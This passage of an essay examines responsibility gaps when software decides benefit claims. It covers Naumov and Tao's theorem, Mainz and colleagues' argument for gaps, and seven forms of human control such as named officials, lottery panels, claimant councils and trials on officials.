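The agency could close its gaps by letting the manager reopen every refusal and decide it herself. But she can't read them all, and authority over a file she knows nothing about doesn't make her responsible in any useful sense. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but he didn't know which was which, so blaming him seems unfair. They therefore add that a person is responsible only if they knew how to force the other result.

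With this addition, a process has no gaps if every path includes someone who knows how to force either result. At a minimum, every path must include someone who knows how to force one result and is able to force the other, perhaps without knowing how, but this is not sufficient to rule out gaps. A manager who can overturn any refusal but does not know which ones are wrong is in Bob's position.

The theorem covers only decisions with two possible results. If there is a third, such as asking for more evidence, one person may be able to prevent each result but not to force any of them, so there is neither a gap nor a dictator. The definition of responsibility is also narrow. Under it, the officer who leaves her key alone is not responsible, although she plainly helped to stop the launch. The definition rests on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise,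 which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated and rejected in 1969.

The theorem also doesn't require the dictator to be exposed to the consequences or to explain herself. A vendor's director living abroad could close every gap even if she could never claim the benefit and no parliament could question her.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Mainz and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can have some moral value. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide claims for financial help. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistake, so some people will miss out on money they are owed either way. If officials decide, an official will also be responsible for wronging those people, which is bad for her, as she may face blame, punishment or guilt.

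They think it is bad for her even if nobody ever finds out. In their example, a parent learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked the other. The parent should hope that Anna wasn't the attacker, even if no one will ever know who was.

Officials also deserve credit for correct decisions, and automation would take that credit away. Mainz and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongs can matter more. Someone who judges two job applications correctly seems to be in a better moral position than someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice, even though each makes two more right decisions than wrong ones.

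They claim only to have found one reason in favour of gaps, and accept that other reasons may outweigh it. In a benefits agency, other reasons usually will. The claimant loses someone who owes her an answer, and a wrongful refusal can harm her far more than being responsible for it harms the official. Equal accuracy would also be hard to maintain if nobody had to answer for mistakes, because fewer people would have a reason to look for them. The argument is most persuasive for clerks who must decide quickly on poor information and would be blamed more than they deserve. An agency can spare them that blame without creating a gap if the people who chose the program take responsibility for it.

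### Seven forms of control

Engin and colleagues argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, which they call the "non-delegable core", however capable the software becomes. Governments could arrange this in several ways.

| Form of control | Exposure | Accountability | Power to correct | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named official | Usually low | To superiors and auditors | Can suspend the program | Learns of a fault too late, or fears the backlog |
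| Minister | Very low | To parliament and voters | Can order changes | Denies knowledge or changes jobs |
| Compensation from the agency's budget | None for managers | To whoever examines the claims | Can repay lost money | Many victims never claim |
| Personal liability | To punishment, not to refusals | To a court | None by itself | Officials avoid useful software |
| Panel drawn by lot | Varies by member | Weak unless it must give reasons | Usually advice only | Organisers narrow the question |
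| Claimants who can halt the program | High | To other claimants, if elected | Can suspend refusals | Delays and extra costs |
| Trial on officials first | Real but temporary | None by itself | Only if the agency acts on the results | Officials' lives differ from claimants' |

### A named official who can suspend the program

An official who can suspend the program comes closest to what the theorem requires, because she decides whether it runs. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as first issued in 2019, required the senior official in charge of a program to assess a system's impact before launch, so a specific person had to think about the whole system and not only about single cases. The directive also sorted systems into four levels of impact, and at the top two a human had to make the final decision.

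In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to stop using high-impact AI systems that failed to meet minimum practices, which included testing before use. But the chief AI officer could waive those practices in writing. The same officer was also supposed to promote AI within the agency, and an official who has championed a program may be slow to admit that it should stop.

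Timing also discourages the official from suspending a program. A backlog appears within days and everyone knows who caused it, whereas the scandal from a fault she leaves in place may come after she has changed jobs. An agency could counter this with a fixed rule. For example, if 30 appeals succeed for the same reason within a month, she would have to suspend the part of the program responsible or publish her reason for keeping it. She would also need staff who understand the software. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

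### Ministers, budgets and personal liability

In parliamentary systems, ministers answer to parliament for their departments, including decisions they didn't make themselves. This suits a responsibility gap because parliament can remove a minister without proving that she intended any harm. Nobody has a right to remain a minister, so removing one doesn't require the proof of guilt that a criminal court needs to imprison someone. In practice, the government's majority usually protects her, and voters judge her party on many issues besides a single benefit. If she does resign, the program keeps running unless her successor changes it.

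Compensation helps claimants more directly, and the agency can owe it even when no one is at fault. It can also make managers notice the cost of errors, but only if most of the people harmed receive it. Suppose the invented agency's software saves $1 million a year in salaries but wrongly refuses 500 more people than the staff did, and each of them loses $3,000. Those extra losses total $1.5 million, which is more than the software saves. But if only 40% of wrongly refused people claim compensation, the agency pays an extra $600,000 and seems to be $400,000 better off.

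To face the full cost, the agency would have to pay $7,500 for each successful claim, which is more than the claimant lost. It would be fairer to find everyone affected by the same fault and pay them without waiting for a claim. Even then, the managers would lose nothing themselves, and if the money came from the agency's ordinary budget, other claimants might get worse service.

Personal liability would make the official bear the loss, as Hammurabi's law did with builders. Taleb and Sandis would probably approve, but an official can control only some of what a program does. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) quotes Robert Sparrow's warning that if the law holds officers responsible when they order the use of autonomous weapons, they will sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

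Liability for every mistake could also make decisions worse. In the invented agency, a manager who could be sued over any of the software's 2,000 mistakes might prefer to keep the staff, who make 5,000, because nobody would blame her for theirs. A narrower rule would punish officials only for what they control, such as hiding legal advice, skipping a required test or misleading an auditor. Prosecutors would still need admissible evidence, and after Robodebt there was too little.

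### Panels drawn by lot

Governments often ask panels of randomly chosen residents for advice on difficult public questions. In principle, such a panel could bring some of the criminal jury's equality to the choice of software. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a panel in Brussels that considered an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during shortages. The organisers drew 20 jurors from about 100 volunteers by a lottery designed to reflect the population. Although the jurors were paid and the three eight-hour sessions were at weekends, only 14 attended the first, 12 the second and 9 the last.

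The researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that the jury had not debated whether AI was necessary or desirable. The expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and nobody from the city's energy-sharing groups gave evidence. The system did not exist, so the researchers couldn't answer when jurors asked what data it would use and how it would decide.

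The jury produced a list of principles, including that the system must meet everyone's primary needs and must not cut off anyone's supply without checking the situation. Pop Stefanija and Heyman had hoped to improve on the abstract guidelines that experts usually write, and they concede that the list resembled them. They still think the process let residents contribute knowledge that expert bodies tend to ignore. The exercise shows that whoever sets the question can decide much of the result in advance, but one jury on an imaginary technology can't show how well a panel would judge a real benefits program.

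A panel on benefits software could read real refusals, question the vendor and vote on whether the agency should keep the program. It would also need members who have dealt with the system as claimants, and a lottery may not select any. If one resident in ten claims the benefit, a panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including no claimants. If attendance falls to nine and claimants are as likely to stay as anyone else, the chance rises to 39%. Organisers could prevent this by reserving places for claimants.

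A binding vote would give the panel more power but would not make it easier to hold responsible. No single member can force the result of a majority vote, so nobody on the panel would be responsible for it by Naumov and Tao's definition. The panel could publish its reasons, and an official who had the power to reject its verdict would have to answer for accepting it.

### Claimants who can halt the program

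An agency could also let claimants elect a council that could suspend automated refusals for 30 days while independent auditors investigate. The council's members would be subject to the program's decisions and would probably hear about faults from other claimants before managers did. This early warning could be valuable, since non-claimants in Britain misjudged what claimants thought of AI.

The effect of a halt depends on what the council can stop. If it halted the whole program, new claimants would wait longer for their first payment. If it halted only refusals, the program could keep approving claims, and the agency's eight reviewers could spend about half an hour reading each refusal. Their appeals work would pile up, so this could last a month but not a year.

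The council's members would also have a stake in its decisions. They gain from a pause in refusals, while taxpayers fund any payments to people who don't qualify. A time limit and a right for the agency to go to court would contain this problem. The council should also have no say in its members' own claims.

### Trying the program on officials first

A trial on officials would subject the people who run a program to its decisions before anyone else. A tax authority could do this easily, because its staff pay tax. A benefits agency could run its staff's pay records through the program as if they had claimed, but the result might be falsely reassuring. Officials on a monthly salary never have five paydays in one month. If everyone in the trial is paid monthly, it will miss any fault in how the program handles such months, however many officials take part.

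The trial would have to copy claimants' circumstances as well as the program. The agency could give officials invented work histories with irregular shifts. It could also withhold some of their travel expenses and give them ten days to produce payslips from an old job before releasing the money, which would teach them how hard it can be to prove a claim. An official waiting for $200 in expenses would still be much safer than a family waiting for money to pay its rent.

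Officials' caution may also fade after the trial. Members of Congress became more willing to support conscription once their sons were too old for the draft. The agency would have to repeat the trial whenever the program changed and include the managers who approved the change among the people tested.
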